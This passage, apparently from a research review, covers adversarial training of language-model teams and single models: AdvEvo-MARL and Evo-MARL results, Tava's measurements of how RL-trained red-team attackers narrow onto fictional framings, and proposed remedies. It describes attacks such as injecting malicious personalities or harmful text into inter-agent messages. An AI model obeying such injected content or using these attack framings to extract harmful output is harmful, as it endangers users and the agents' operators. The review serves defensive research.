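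This formula works less well for the attackers. They all receive the same reward for the team's final output, so subtracting the baseline cancels that reward and leaves only differences in formatting. If the formula were applied literally, attackers would never learn to attack better. A baseline averaged over many episodes would solve this, and the code may well use one, since Pan and colleagues report steadier learning with their baseline than without it.

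The two methods compare like this:

| | Evo-MARL | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | a pool of texts changed by mutation, crossover and selection | language models trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Team's networks | one, shared by all agents | several separate models |
| Team's reward | final response only | each agent's response and the final one |
| Communication in tests | a chain, or three agents reviewing another's answer | chain, tree, or everyone to everyone |
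| Compared with | untrained teams | untrained teams, two other defences, a fixed pool of attacks |

### What AdvEvo-MARL's tests found

The tests covered three ways of attacking a team of three. One gives a randomly chosen agent a malicious personality, another inserts harmful text into the messages between agents, and the last alters the user's instructions. The two rival defences were self-checking, where every agent examines its input before responding, and a guard agent that monitors all messages. The table averages the results of seven tests for 7-billion-parameter models, with the commercial model GPT-4o-mini for reference. *Contagion* is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point:

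| Team | Attacks that succeed: chain | Tree | Everyone to everyone | Contagion: everyone to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% | 50.3% |
| Self-checking | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
| Guard agent | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% | 33.0% |
| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

AdvEvo-MARL clearly beat the untrained team and self-checking. It beat a single guard agent by only two to four points, although it does not need the extra agent. In teams where every agent talks to every other, GPT-4o-mini, which had none of this training, was far safer.

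The contagion figures show that harmful text still spread. Pan and colleagues write that their models try to keep contagion below 35% in all settings, but their table has values up to 50%. They also cite 65.53% as the success rate of attacks on another defence, but the table lists that number as a contagion rate.

On the three task benchmarks, the 3B team lost at most three points of accuracy and the 7B team improved on all three. These scores come from ordinary problems, so unlike win rates under attack in StarCraft, they do not measure how well the team performs while one member is hostile.

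The most useful comparison in AdvEvo-MARL is with a team trained against a fixed pool of attacks. Training against learning attackers instead lowered the attack success rate by 12 points when one agent had a malicious personality, but only marginally in the other two scenarios. The test attacks came from public collections rather than from the method's own attackers, which avoids a weakness of ROMANCE's tests. But these attacks did not adapt to the finished team, and Pan and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it.

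They also report that the attacks became more diverse during training, and suggest that this made the defenders more robust. Their diversity score measures how far the attacks have moved from the starting pool, so it could be high even if every attacker converged on the same new attack.

### How learned attacks lose their variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that an attacker trained with GRPO settles on a narrow set of approaches. Tava reproduced and measured this effect in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026). Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In Tava's experiment, one attacker writes a single message to one defender, which answers once, so the experiment does not involve teams.

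Training works in rounds:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier gives each attack a reward of 1 if the defender produced the harmful content and 0 otherwise.
2. The attacker learns from these rewards with GRPO. It then writes new attacks and learns from those too.
3. The defender learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it gave. It also practises answering harmless requests, so that it does not come to refuse everything.

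Each of three runs lasted 12 rounds, with 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the defender. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, and used a separate model to turn every attack into a vector. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) compares the spread of these vectors with their spread before training:

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

Here d_b(u) is the average distance between the attacks on request b after u updates. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Differences between attacks on different requests do not count as variety, since those attacks would differ anyway.

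After 12 rounds, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Fictional or hypothetical framings accounted for 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% at the end. Attacks also grew longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the three ADR values to about 0.7, so length explains part of the decline.

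The decline took time. ADR first rose above 1 in two runs, and none of the runs met Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity at round 4 or 8. Tava decided to stop after seeing late results, so the reported margins are somewhat optimistic.

A follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, asked whether the defender drives the narrowing by blocking one attack after another. It compared ordinary training with training against a defender that never changes, and with training at half the attacker's learning rate:

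| Training | ADR after 12 attacker updates | ADR after 24 | Attacks that succeed after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Attacker learns at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacks became less varied even when the defender was fixed. Each setup was run only once, and two of the runs already differed by 0.16 after two updates, while their training was still identical. The evidence on timing is therefore weak, but all three runs ended well below 1.

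Tava traces the narrowing to the reward. If four of 16 attacks on a request succeed, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The calculation does not depend on whether the four successes resemble one another. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often. These results are consistent with training that amplifies whatever already works, although Tava did not measure whether an update makes a given attack more likely.

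The same problem arose in the guarding game, where rewarding attackers only for success did nothing to keep them different from one another. It may also affect Evo-MARL, whose pool keeps attacks because they succeed, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how varied the pool was.

### Remedies

Tava's first study tested no remedy for the fall in diversity. Its four safeguards, such as limiting the size of each update, were meant to keep training steady, and diversity fell with all four in place. The follow-up proposes adding a reward for attacks that differ from one another, but leaves testing it to later work.

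Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to make attacks more varied by adjusting the randomness of the attacker's choice of words. A bonus for randomness raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered their success rate from 84% to 73%. The other method, which balances the updates that increase and decrease randomness, changed neither number. The researchers read the attacks and found that both attackers still relied on a few fictional or professional framings with different surface details. They conclude that the reward has to favour new strategies rather than new wording.

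Training against the stronger of two attackers cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of quite different attacks, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because the training attacks lacked variety, and suggest also training the defender on attacks from other sources.

Other researchers have used the ideas behind RAP and ROMANCE to protect single language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three methods. One trains a defender against a diverse population of attackers. Another replays past failures so that the defender does not forget them. A third makes attacks stop working once the attacker has found them, so the attacker has to look for new ones.

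### What carries over from games

Training attackers and defenders in turn, keeping a population of attackers, and storing past attacks all carry over to language models with little change. Measuring the diversity of attacks is harder because very different texts can have the same effect, as differently altered messages could in MA3C. A measure like MA3C's could compare the defender's responses instead of the wording of the attacks.

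The attack budget does not transfer directly from StarCraft to teams of language models. A StarCraft battle has many steps, but a chain of three agents may exchange only a few messages, so one altered message can decide the outcome. Evo-MARL sets no attack budget, and when the analyst is the first victim, every response in the chain contains an attack. RADAR's limit on the number of hostile agents transfers more easily. The AdvEvo-MARL test with one malicious agent out of three corresponds to an antagonist ratio of one third.

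ROMANCE's rule for forced actions has no obvious counterpart either. It needs a value estimate for each action, but a language model can write an enormous number of different responses, and these methods don't estimate a value for each one. MA3C's limit on the size of a change is no easier to translate, because changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Tava capped attacks at 300 tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, which limits their length but not the harm they can do.
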